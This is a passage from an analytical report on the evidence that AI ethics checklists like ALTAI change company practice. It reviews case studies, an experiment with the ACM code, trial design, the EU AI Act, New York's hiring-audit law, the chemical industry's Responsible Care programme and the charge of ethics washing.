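They chose the tools for variety, so four in 37 is not an estimate for all responsible AI tools, and companies may have run unpublished evaluations. But the larger review by Deng and colleagues had similar results. Besides the two controlled experiments already mentioned, it found only three studies that used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people while watching them work.

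The same review suggests why a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. In the earlier studies, teams that tested for fairness often did so because of a public incident or because one employee pushed for it. If a company adopts a checklist after a scandal and its next product is fairer, the scandal may explain most of the improvement.

With so little data, some early conclusions relied on theory. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 sets of guidelines, asked whether they affected decisions in AI, and answered, "No, most often not." The main argument, that ethics has no way to enforce its own rules, is a good reason to expect small effects but doesn't measure them.

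### Three case studies

The next table separates four kinds of change in three cases: a Finnish company's review of its staffing software, five student projects, and an ethics audit at the drug company AstraZeneca.

| What changed | Staffing software | Student projects | AstraZeneca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Interviewees considered topics that were new to them | Teams discussed misuse and job losses | Some staff rethought their projects, while others had not heard of the rules |
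| Documents | Five proposed improvements | A record of ethical decisions and the reasons for them | A compliance document and an online playbook |
| Process | No change reported | Group discussions, but no wish to keep using the method | A review board, an advice service and new local procedures |
| Product | Proposals only | One team added biometric registration | Not measured |

Siili Solutions, a digital consultancy with more than 750 employees, uses software called Seeker to match its consultants with customers' projects. Researchers at the company interviewed ten colleagues about it: three sales managers, five supervisors and two consultants. They had 11 questions about whether users understood Seeker's recommendations and 15 about its benefits, the relevant rules and the company's values. The questions were open-ended, so the interviews were closer to guided conversations than a checklist,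 but the company was still voluntarily reviewing its own AI system.

The interviews revealed faults in Seeker. It ranked consultants by the keywords in their profiles without showing where each keyword came from, so a consultant who had only expressed an interest in a skill could look like one who had used it on real projects. One supervisor always checked the profiles by hand. Seeker also ignored the ratings, from 0 to 5, that the company asked consultants to give for how much they wanted to use each skill.

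The researchers proposed that Seeker show the source of each keyword and take account of consultants' wishes, including which industries they refused to work for. They also wanted it to check whether its recommendations differed by sensitive characteristics such as age. These proposals are specific enough for an engineer to start work on, unlike most of ALTAI's stock recommendations. But the published account ends with the proposals, and the researchers describe the work as a first step.

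The company might have made some of the changes anyway. Showing where a keyword came from is an ordinary usability fix, and sales managers had a commercial reason to ask for it. A routine product review seems less likely to have led to the check for differences by age, so if the company built that check, it would be better evidence that the ethical questions made a difference.

Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, tested RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics for making ethical decisions. Five teams of four or five undergraduates at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland spent ten weeks designing a futuristic product and building a prototype. The course required them to use the method and present their ethical reasoning on a poster. The researchers interviewed each team afterwards.

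All five teams criticized the RESOLVEDD method. One team, which had remembered it only after designing something, said, "It was a burden for us." The teams mostly dealt with ethical questions in ordinary group discussions and then used RESOLVEDD to write up the results for the course. The write-ups recorded what the teams had decided and why, but did not settle who would be accountable if a product hurt someone. Some teams left that responsibility to the user.

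One team changed its design after discussing how people might misuse its product. It decided to treat the product as a vehicle and register it biometrically, so that only the owner could use it. This would deter thieves but require storing fingerprints or similar data, creating a privacy risk that the team would have to address.

Vakkuri and Kemell conclude that the mere presence of an ethical tool makes developers more responsible, even when its use is mandatory. This is too strong for a study of five teams with no comparison group. Members of the team that added the registration had worried that someone might steal the product and kill somebody with it, and they could easily have thought of that risk without a nine-step method. Vakkuri and Kemell also leave open whether any other ethical method would have worked as well.

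They defend using students by citing research that found only minor differences between students and professionals in software engineering. That may be true of many programming tasks, but these students had no customers to lose, while a company would have had to weigh the cost of biometric registration against its sales.

AstraZeneca, a large company, put much more effort into assessing its use of AI. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an ethics audit in late 2021. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. The company hired outside auditors rather than assessing itself, but no law required the audit, and the auditors judged the company against its own ethics principles.

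AstraZeneca had published those principles in November 2020. It then wrote a compliance document that turned them into more specific statements, created an online playbook for developers, and set up an internal advice service and a board to review high-risk uses of AI. These initiatives were separate from the audit and did not result from it.

The audit's own effect seems to have come largely from people expecting it. Managers talked to their teams about the principles because auditors were coming, and parts of the business had a reason to develop procedures to show the auditors. One employee worried that the preparations were taking too much attention. A team that fills in ALTAI alone has no deadline or outside reader to prepare for.

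One employee said that working with the ethics team "gave me new points to consider when developing an AI solution", but some parts of the company still did not know about the compliance document during the audit. Comparing their projects with those of colleagues who knew about it would have given a rough idea of the document's effect, although the two groups probably differed in other ways.

The auditors did not examine any code, datasets or model outputs. One participant said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" When the auditors asked about the data behind a system that involved an outside partner, the same participant replied that the company had no access to that data. AstraZeneca also had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to choose projects for closer review, and a manager who wanted a good result could have offered the best-documented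 ones.

Mökander and Floridi chose to describe the difficulties of auditing rather than measure how the audit affected the AI systems. They acknowledge that an audit without technical tests cannot verify what a self-learning system will do over time. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly what one full-time employee works in a year. That effort would be worthwhile if it prevented one serious error in a clinical trial, but hard to justify if it only improved the paperwork.

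The researchers had ties to the company. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, although the university administered the money. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024) extends the observation to two years. Three of its authors worked in the company's data office and had helped shape the programme, so they knew it well but also had a reason to want it to look successful.

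The auditors avoided yes-or-no checklists and asked open questions about how and why staff had built each system. One of them told the researchers that the best information came from "asking relevant follow-up questions". The Finnish students also found discussion more useful than the formal method. Conversation may therefore matter more than the checklist. If so, a company might do as well with a good meeting and no checklist.

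### Documented changes to products

The biometric registration is one of the few design changes that researchers have linked to an ethical assessment. The dental researchers made another when they added a disclaimer for users after a low ALTAI score, but it did not change how the software estimates users' age. When asked whether its assessment would affect the future service, the Norwegian marketplace replied that the analysis was "very little useful".

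A convincing case that a checklist changed a product would need a record that the team had not known about a fault, evidence that a question on the checklist led someone to look for it, and a change to the product as a result. Even then, the team might have found the fault later in routine testing without the checklist.

Amazon scrapped a recruitment tool that had become biased against women after learning from the records of mostly male recruits. Vakkuri and Kemell use the case as an example of how costly it can be to discover an ethical problem late. They do not connect Amazon's decision with an ethics checklist, so the case shows only that companies sometimes abandon biased software.

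Counting published cases could understate or overstate the effect of checklists, because companies have reasons to hide near misses and to advertise successes. Some of the most useful effects may also go unrecorded. For example, if a question about bias leads an engineer to collect better data from the start, nobody would record the fault this prevented.

Delays are even harder to interpret, because software is often late for other reasons. A manager may blame an ethics review for a delay caused by a missing component, or cite a technical problem to avoid admitting an ethical one. Researchers would need to see the schedule from before the assessment as well as the reasons people gave afterwards.

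### An experiment with a code of ethics

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, affected how people said they would act. Their design was stronger than that of any of the case studies. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States, each with at least five years' experience.

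Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The other read that it was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

Everyone then read 11 scenarios in random order, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Most of the scenarios came from an online forum for programmers or an earlier study of company codes. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to cheat emissions tests. In another, which resembled a dispute over self-driving car code that an engineer had taken from Waymo, participants could stay late at the office or download data to a personal drive to work at home.

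The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any scenario. In the Waymo scenario, 5 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (10%) chose to download the data, as did 6 of the 56 who didn't see it (11%). The counts for the Volkswagen scenario imply that 21 professionals in each group would have written the cheating software (43% with the code and 38% without). Excluding the two students who neither opened the code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the background page did not change the result.

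The professionals' answers differed most on a question about intellectual property, where 71% of those who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those who didn't. In a single comparison, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 40. But the researchers made 22 comparisons, 11 for students and 11 for professionals, so the probability of at least one such gap by chance was roughly 40%. The two groups of students answered that question almost identically (45% and 47%), which also suggests that the gap among professionals was due to chance.

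The experiment was too small to rule out moderate effects. On a question that divided people evenly, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 27 percentage points among professionals and 35 among students, and correcting for the many comparisons raises both thresholds. If the code had changed one in ten developers' minds, the researchers would probably have missed it.

The comparison group had also read a sentence saying that the company's culture valued ethics, so the experiment tested whether the ACM code adds anything to a general reminder, not whether it is better than no reminder. The general reminder may already have had whatever effect the code could have had.

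NC State (2018), the researchers' university, quoted Murphy-Hill as saying that they were "unable to find any effect of the code of ethics". Some later papers draw conclusions that go beyond this result. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) uses the experiment to support a broader claim that ethical guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. Mökander and Floridi cite it to argue that simply having a checklist isn't enough, although nobody in the experiment had one.

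Research on ethics codes in other fields is more mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. One small null result does not outweigh that earlier work, especially since all these studies used simulated decisions.

A checklist might succeed where a code fails because it can help a team notice a problem. Participants didn't have to notice one themselves, because the scenarios presented each of them with a clear dilemma. In a real project, the team may not have realised that its training data contains very few older patients, and a checklist question about who is missing from the data could lead someone to look.

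A checklist can also require evidence, such as test results for each group of users. The participants in the experiment answered alone and their answers had no consequences, whereas a product team has members who may disagree and, in a well-run company, a manager who reads the answers.

However, developers on real projects face pressures that a questionnaire lacks. A developer who says she would refuse to release unsafe software may give in when her manager insists, so a checklist could do worse in a company than in an experiment. McNamara and colleagues' result is most relevant to checklists that resemble a code of ethics, with general statements that people read and accept, and much less relevant to those that require a team to run a test and show somebody the result.

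Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked if they recognised any news stories, and none of them would have written the cheating software, compared with about 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues, who had not planned this comparison, suggest that linking a decision to a notorious case might influence developers. But students who follow such news may have been more cautious anyway. Checklist writers could easily test the idea by putting a real case beside each question.

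### A trial with product teams

A laboratory test can show whether a tool can work, but Berman and colleagues argue that it matters more whether the tool makes a difference in practice. The best way to find out would be to assign real product teams at random. A company introducing a checklist could draw lots to decide which teams start now and which start a year later, as the Commission could have done in its pilot.

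Before the draw, the researchers should publish what main outcome they will measure and how. A good choice would be whether the released version has a serious fault from an agreed list. For hiring software, one such fault might be recommending women at least 10% less often than equally qualified men. Testers who don't know which teams used the checklist should examine every product.

The researchers shouldn't rely on teams to report their own improvements. A checklist makes people write things down, so the teams that used it would record more changes even if their products were no better.

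Suppose that 40% of products have a serious fault without the checklist, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 25%. The usual formula for the number of teams in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of faulty products in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a nonexistent effect to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

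- Variation without the checklist: 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24
- Variation with the checklist: 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875
- Teams per group: 7.84 × 0.4275 / 0.15² ≈ 149

The trial would therefore need about 150 teams in each group. The number depends heavily on how large an effect the researchers want to detect.

| Faulty products without the checklist | With the checklist | Teams per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
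| 40% | 10% | About 30 | 60 |
| 40% | 20% | About 80 | 160 |
| 40% | 25% | About 150 | 300 |
| 40% | 30% | About 350 | 700 |

Some teams will receive the checklist and never fill it in. The researchers should still count them in the checklist group, because the teams that do finish are probably more careful to begin with. Including the teams that didn't finish makes the measured effect smaller. If 60% of teams completed the checklist, and it reduced faults among them by 25 percentage points and had no effect on the rest, the reduction across the whole group would be 15 points (0.6 × 25).

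The analysis should also include teams that drop a product because the checklist revealed that it was dangerous, since leaving them out would hide cases where the checklist worked. The researchers could count a cancelled product as one that exposed no users to a fault. They could report cancellations, delays and staff hours separately, so that a checklist that only scared teams out of releasing anything would not appear effective.

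Teams in the same department talk to each other, so the comparison group might start using the questions early. Assigning whole departments to one group or the other would reduce this problem but require more teams, because teams in the same department tend to have similar results. With five teams per department and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4. The trial would then need 210 teams per group, or 420 teams in 84 departments. Twenty companies with 21 teams each could provide about that many, and their results would apply more widely than those of a single company.

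A third group could meet to discuss possible harms without a checklist. This would show whether the checklist's questions add anything to the discussion, which the Finnish students and AstraZeneca's auditors both seemed to value more than the questions. Adding this group would bring the total to 630 teams, and the trial would need even more if the meeting worked nearly as well as the checklist.

A single large company could first run a smaller trial that measures an earlier step, such as whether teams test for bias before release. If 30% of teams normally do and the company hopes to reach 60%, the same formula gives 40 teams per group, before any allowance for departments. If the checklist didn't increase testing, it would be unlikely to make products fairer, and the company could avoid paying for the larger trial.

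The company would have to keep the checklist's wording fixed during the trial, which may annoy teams used to improving their tools every few weeks. Berman and colleagues acknowledge that software companies constantly change their tools and working practices, but they note that education researchers still manage to run trials in schools even though pupils change classes, governments change policies and teachers go on strike.

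If a company refuses to assign the checklist at random, researchers could compare a division that adopts it early with one that adopts it later. Suppose the share of faulty products fell from 40% to 28% in the first division and from 38% to 33% in the second over the same period. The estimated effect would be the difference between the two falls, 12 − 5 = 7 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if both divisions would otherwise have improved by the same amount, which is doubtful if the most enthusiastic division volunteered to go first.

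## What changed when law, customers or outside checkers were involved

When a company fills in ALTAI voluntarily, usually nothing outside the company depends on the answers. If a legal duty, a demanding customer or an outside checker is involved, the company can face consequences for a careless answer. Practitioners say that data protection law and the prospect of AI law have helped them win budgets for responsible AI work. Whether outside pressure improves products is much less certain. A New York law on hiring software led few employers to publish audits, and American chemical companies that assessed themselves under an industry programme did not cut pollution faster than companies outside it.

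### From the seven requirements to the AI Act

A manager who expects no penalty may see a €40,000 bias test as a waste of money. If skipping the test carries a 5% risk of a €2 million fine, the expected fine is €100,000, so the test is cheaper.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, created duties of this kind. Its introductory paragraphs cite the expert group's 2019 Guidelines and list the seven requirements as non-binding principles. The binding articles cover most of the same subjects, but mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan.

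| Requirement in ALTAI | Main duties for high-risk systems under the Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | A design that lets people oversee the system and stop it |
| Robustness and safety | Suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and a process for managing risks |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality checks on training data (the GDPR separately protects personal data) |
| Transparency | Automatic logs and clear instructions for deployers |
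| Fairness | A search for likely bias in the data, and access for people with disabilities |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Few specific duties, and environmental goals are mostly voluntary |
| Accountability | Technical documentation, quality management and monitoring after sale |

Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score borrowers, must also assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights. ALTAI recommends a similar assessment.

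The Act still relies heavily on self-assessment. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, including hiring, the company that provides the system checks its own compliance. Unlike with ALTAI, a large company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

ALTAI remains voluntary, and completing it doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act. Companies have few duties for most systems outside the high-risk categories, although they generally have to make clear that a chatbot is not a person. The Act encourages companies to adopt voluntary codes of conduct for these systems, based partly on the 2019 Guidelines. The Norwegian marketplace's recommender would almost certainly be in this group.

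The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. General-purpose models follow a separate timetable. Because the high-risk duties have not started, nobody can know yet whether they make systems safer or fairer.

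EU research funding has had a requirement of this kind for longer. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, complete an ethics self-assessment that incorporates ALTAI. Independent experts can review a proposal's ethics and make the grant depend on certain safeguards, so an applicant who ignores the questions may lose funding. But the Human Brain Project's ALTAI survey showed that this pressure doesn't guarantee careful answers.

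### How legal pressure wins budgets

Deng and colleagues found in their review that practitioners often cite legal risk when they ask for money. A data scientist who says the company can't sell its product without fairness testing is more likely to get a budget than one who says the testing is morally right. This argument works especially well in companies that already have legal and compliance departments. Expected laws can have the same effect, and companies have set up policies and hired staff before anyone could enforce the rules.

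The history of privacy law supports these accounts. In studies from before 2022, developers' main concern was privacy, which they linked to the GDPR and California's privacy law. Privacy ranked first in all four of the review's surveys that compared practitioners' priorities. European practitioners were also more aware of responsible AI than others and often mentioned EU rules. Law is probably only part of the reason, since German practitioners also pointed to their country's tradition of works councils.

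Legal pressure can also produce requirements that companies do little to support. In finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, companies often required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or people with the right expertise. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company creates committees and documents that satisfy a regulator without changing what it does. They cite Lauren Edelman's research on American discrimination law, which showed that personnel departments' compliance procedures could operate without real reform. Vague laws make this worse if courts accept the procedures as evidence that a company took care.

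McCormack and colleagues interviewed 15 Irish and British practitioners. Seven thought fines or orders to stop an activity helped at least somewhat to control companies, but five of those seven also worried that fines were too low or not effective enough. Eleven of the 15 said there was a lack of standards specific to trustworthy AI, so a company that wanted to comply might not know what would count as enough.

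Researchers can use the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the August 2026 deadline, to test how much expected law matters. If companies were spending mainly because of the deadline, those with high-risk systems should have cut or delayed spending after the postponement more than similar companies without them. If both groups carried on as before, customers or the companies' own values may have mattered more than the practitioners' accounts suggest.

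### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires much more than ALTAI does. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues trained 155 students to look for the audit results and notices as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each.

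The researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit report and 12 a notice.

Despite the small numbers, the other employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. An employer can say that its recruiters give the score the same weight as other factors, and outsiders have no way to check.

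Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

The true compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. If 20% did, about 78 employers owed an audit and 23% of them published one, but if 80% did, the rate was about 6%. Some employers may also have sent notices by email, which the students would not have seen because they didn't apply for jobs. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or restaurants.

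The law also gives employers a reason to hide bad results. It sets no limit on bias, but a published audit can help someone sue for discrimination under other laws. American regulators use a rule of thumb that an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests a tool may be discriminating. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so if a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7.

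Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but the published audits probably aren't typical. Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues (2024) for *Auditing Work* said that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, failed the 0.8 test. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. In theory, breaking the law could cost an employer up to $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost far more.

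Enforcement was weak as well. Under the law, the city's enforcement agency could investigate only in response to complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know it was used. The rules also largely left auditors to decide how to access a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

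Wright and colleagues found 19 public audit reports a month after the law took effect, including five from software vendors. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected 44. The two teams searched in different ways, so part of the increase may come from a more thorough search. Even 44 is a small number for a city with so many large employers.

The AI Act gives companies some of the same discretion. A provider can decide that a system in a high-risk category is not high-risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. However, the provider must write down its reasons, and the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so most software that ranks applicants probably doesn't qualify. A regulator would therefore have a document to examine, which outsiders in New York often don't.

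### What customers can demand

A supplier feels a lost sale much sooner than it would feel a fine. Deng and colleagues cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which work on explaining AI decisions won support inside companies once customers visibly asked for it. In another study, German developers named clients' demands as one reason their companies had formal requirements for explainability. Companies have a stronger reason to do this work when a sale depends on it than when they are promised only that responsible AI will eventually help their reputation.

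This evidence comes from practitioners' accounts of how their companies made decisions, so it doesn't show how often customers ask or whether the resulting products treated people better. The customer is also often not the person at risk. An employer that buys hiring software may insist on clear explanations because its recruiters want them, but never ask about the older applicants the software rejects.

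Customers also need to tell good products from bad ones. In what economists call a "market for lemons", buyers of used cars can't recognise the good ones, so they won't pay extra for them and honest sellers lose out. Buyers of AI have a similar problem, as the Norwegian marketplace did with its recommender. The AI Act should eventually help by requiring providers of high-risk systems to tell deployers about each system's accuracy and known risks. A hospital could then compare two suppliers' figures before signing a contract.

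### Self-assessment in the chemical industry

Researchers have not yet compared AI checklists with and without outside verification, but they have closely studied a similar programme in the American chemical industry. The industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, when public trust in chemical companies was low after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. Each year they assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive.

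The codes listed areas for companies to work on but set no targets. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a company could meet this requirement by using less office paper. No outsider had to check the reports. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

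King and Lenox could measure the results because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that prediction.

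Companies that joined the programme tended to pollute more than others of their size and type. In one analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. A second analysis compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox found no sign in either analysis that membership sped up improvement. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction that had little to do with the programme.

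The comparison of the same companies over time was weak because few of them joined or left during the study. Some companies may also have joined when they were struggling to reduce pollution, and these might have improved slowly even if they hadn't joined.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this problem with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. An earlier version of their paper gives the example of a company under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. That pressure might make the company more likely to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member for reasons unrelated to that plant's own pollution. The method assumes that cleaner technology at the New Jersey plant doesn't also help the one in Louisiana.

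Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of progress. Members' pollution may still have fallen, but more slowly than it would have without membership.

Membership might have made things worse by protecting companies from criticism. King and Lenox describe the programme as a possible "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike and gives members something to point to after an accident. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to other companies after the programme began. King also reported in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing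 public concern. The companies therefore seem to have benefited whether or not they reduced air pollution.

The results for accidents were much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants a year, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same. Both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

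The same programme seems to have worked better against accidents than against pollution, perhaps because an explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, an AI checklist may be better at preventing crashes and data leaks, which hurt the company, than unfair decisions about people who are not its customers.

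### What outside certification added

Responsible Care required independent certification from 2005. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared accidents at members' facilities with those at similar non-members before and after the change, using data on 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010. Certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Members may also have already made the easiest safety improvements before certification began.

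The certifiers' task may be another reason. They checked whether a company had a system for managing safety and the environment, not whether its accidents or emissions were below a set level. A company with well-organised paperwork could pass even if its plant was old and leaking. In the same way, an AI auditor who confirmed only that a company had a bias policy could pass a company whose AI was biased.

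King later became more optimistic about Responsible Care. In the article for Tuck School of Business, he described evidence that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. The evidence covers the programme as a whole, so it doesn't show how much certification contributed.

Two of the practitioners McCormack and colleagues interviewed said that auditors faced financial pressure to find companies compliant. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may worry about losing next year's contract if her report is strict. A regulator or a customer could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor and having the company pay the fee into a common fund.

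King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry, whose own safety body seems to have been more successful. That body twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and the regulator inspected the plants and ordered one to shut down. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can both discover poor performance and penalise it. Job applicants in New York can't do either if they don't know that an employer uses a tool.

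### How far the comparison carries

Responsible Care resembles ALTAI in the features that probably matter most. In both, companies judge themselves, the questions are mostly about procedures, and a poor answer brings no penalty. The chemical programme was stricter in some ways, because the chief executive had to sign the report and send it to the association. If these requirements did not speed up pollution cuts, a form that nobody outside the company reads seems unlikely to do better.

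But ALTAI has no membership list or logo, so a company with something to hide gains little by completing it. It may therefore attract fewer of the companies that wanted Responsible Care's protection. Some AI faults are also cheaper to fix than a chemical plant's emissions. A team can sometimes retrain a model in a few days, whereas cutting emissions may require equipment worth millions of dollars. A checklist that reveals an AI fault that is cheap to fix could help even without outside pressure.

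The largest difference is what outsiders can measure. The law made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not it had joined Responsible Care, so researchers could discover that members were not improving faster than non-members. AI companies have no general duty to publish how often their systems make unfair or harmful decisions, so an AI version of Responsible Care could fail in the same way for years without outsiders being able to prove it.

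## The charge of ethics washing, and the replies to it

People who accuse a company of ethics washing usually make several claims at once: that it uses ethics to look responsible, that it behaves as before, that its display of ethics delays or weakens the law, and that it intends this effect. Each claim needs its own evidence. There is fairly good evidence that some companies care a lot about appearing ethical, but much weaker evidence that checklists have held back the law or that companies planned this.

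| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies use checklists to look responsible | Advertisements or statements to lawmakers that mention a checklist | Companies that complete one and tell nobody |
| Their conduct doesn't change | Products that improve no faster than those of similar companies without a checklist | Faults that a team found through the checklist and fixed |
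| The checklists delay or weaken law | Lawmakers who dropped or softened a rule because of them | Laws that build on them |
| Companies intend this | Internal messages, or staff who describe the plan | Costly changes that the public would never notice |

### How the red lines disappeared

The best-known critic from inside the AI HLEG is Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. In slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019, he defined ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation (Metzinger, 2019). By this definition, even a company that improved its products could be ethics washing if its aim was to delay, avoid or replace regulation.

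His main evidence is the way the group drafted the 2019 Guidelines. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, they proposed red lines that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Metzinger says that industry members then pushed to remove the term. The final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", but describes concerns and tensions that organisations should weigh.

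Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, gave a similar account, saying that the head of the trade body DIGITALEUROPE had made sure the term was removed. The head of that body declined to comment. Companies held 23 of the 52 seats, or 26 including trade associations, while only four members were ethicists. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment, but the two had worked together on passages that the group did not use.

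This account comes from people who lost the argument, but two of them were members of the group, and they agree on what happened. It is therefore quite likely that industry members wanted the red lines removed, though their reasons are less clear.

Industry was not behind every cut, though someone who only compared the drafts could easily have blamed lobbyists for all of them. Klöver and Fanta also report that a section on long-term risks, such as machines that develop consciousness, shrank to a footnote. The pressure for that change came especially from two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, who threatened to leave the group if the section stayed.

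Metzinger called the finished Guidelines "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on the subject, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. In an interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021), he said that Europe's basic idea of competing through trustworthy AI was right. He mainly objected to having guidelines without binding, enforceable rules.

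### Whether companies use checklists to look responsible

Hagendorff argues that ethics appeals to companies because nobody can enforce it. A company can publish principles, or join an association such as the Partnership on AI, and point to this when critics ask whether it is serious. Principles can also take little work to write. Microsoft's, at 75 words, were the shortest of the 21 documents he compared. He explains why a company might use ethics this way, but he did not measure how many do.

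Some direct evidence comes from interviews in *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) with 17 people at technology companies that had more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Most were responsible for ethics at their company. One engineer admitted that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". A consultant conceded that such work could look like ethics washing. The researchers found that companies made a show of effort through white papers, blog posts and reorganisations that created new ethics initiatives.

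Deng and colleagues cite the study by Metcalf and colleagues and one by Mittal and colleagues as evidence that organisations sometimes adopt fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations. Neither study strongly supports this. Metcalf and colleagues describe a general concern with appearances but do not trace why any company adopted a particular tool. They also say that the ethics staff were not there simply to smooth over outside pressure, as public relations staff might be. Mittal and colleagues' study, *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms* (2023), examines datasets, including whether medical images come with information about patients' age and ethnicity, and that kind of evidence can't reveal a company's motives.

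Defenders of private self-assessment can reply that it makes no public claim. ALTAI's answers are confidential, so a company that completes the list and tells nobody gains no reputation from it. This is a good reply until the company mentions the assessment publicly, for example in a sales brochure. Confidentiality then helps the company, because customers can't see the answers.

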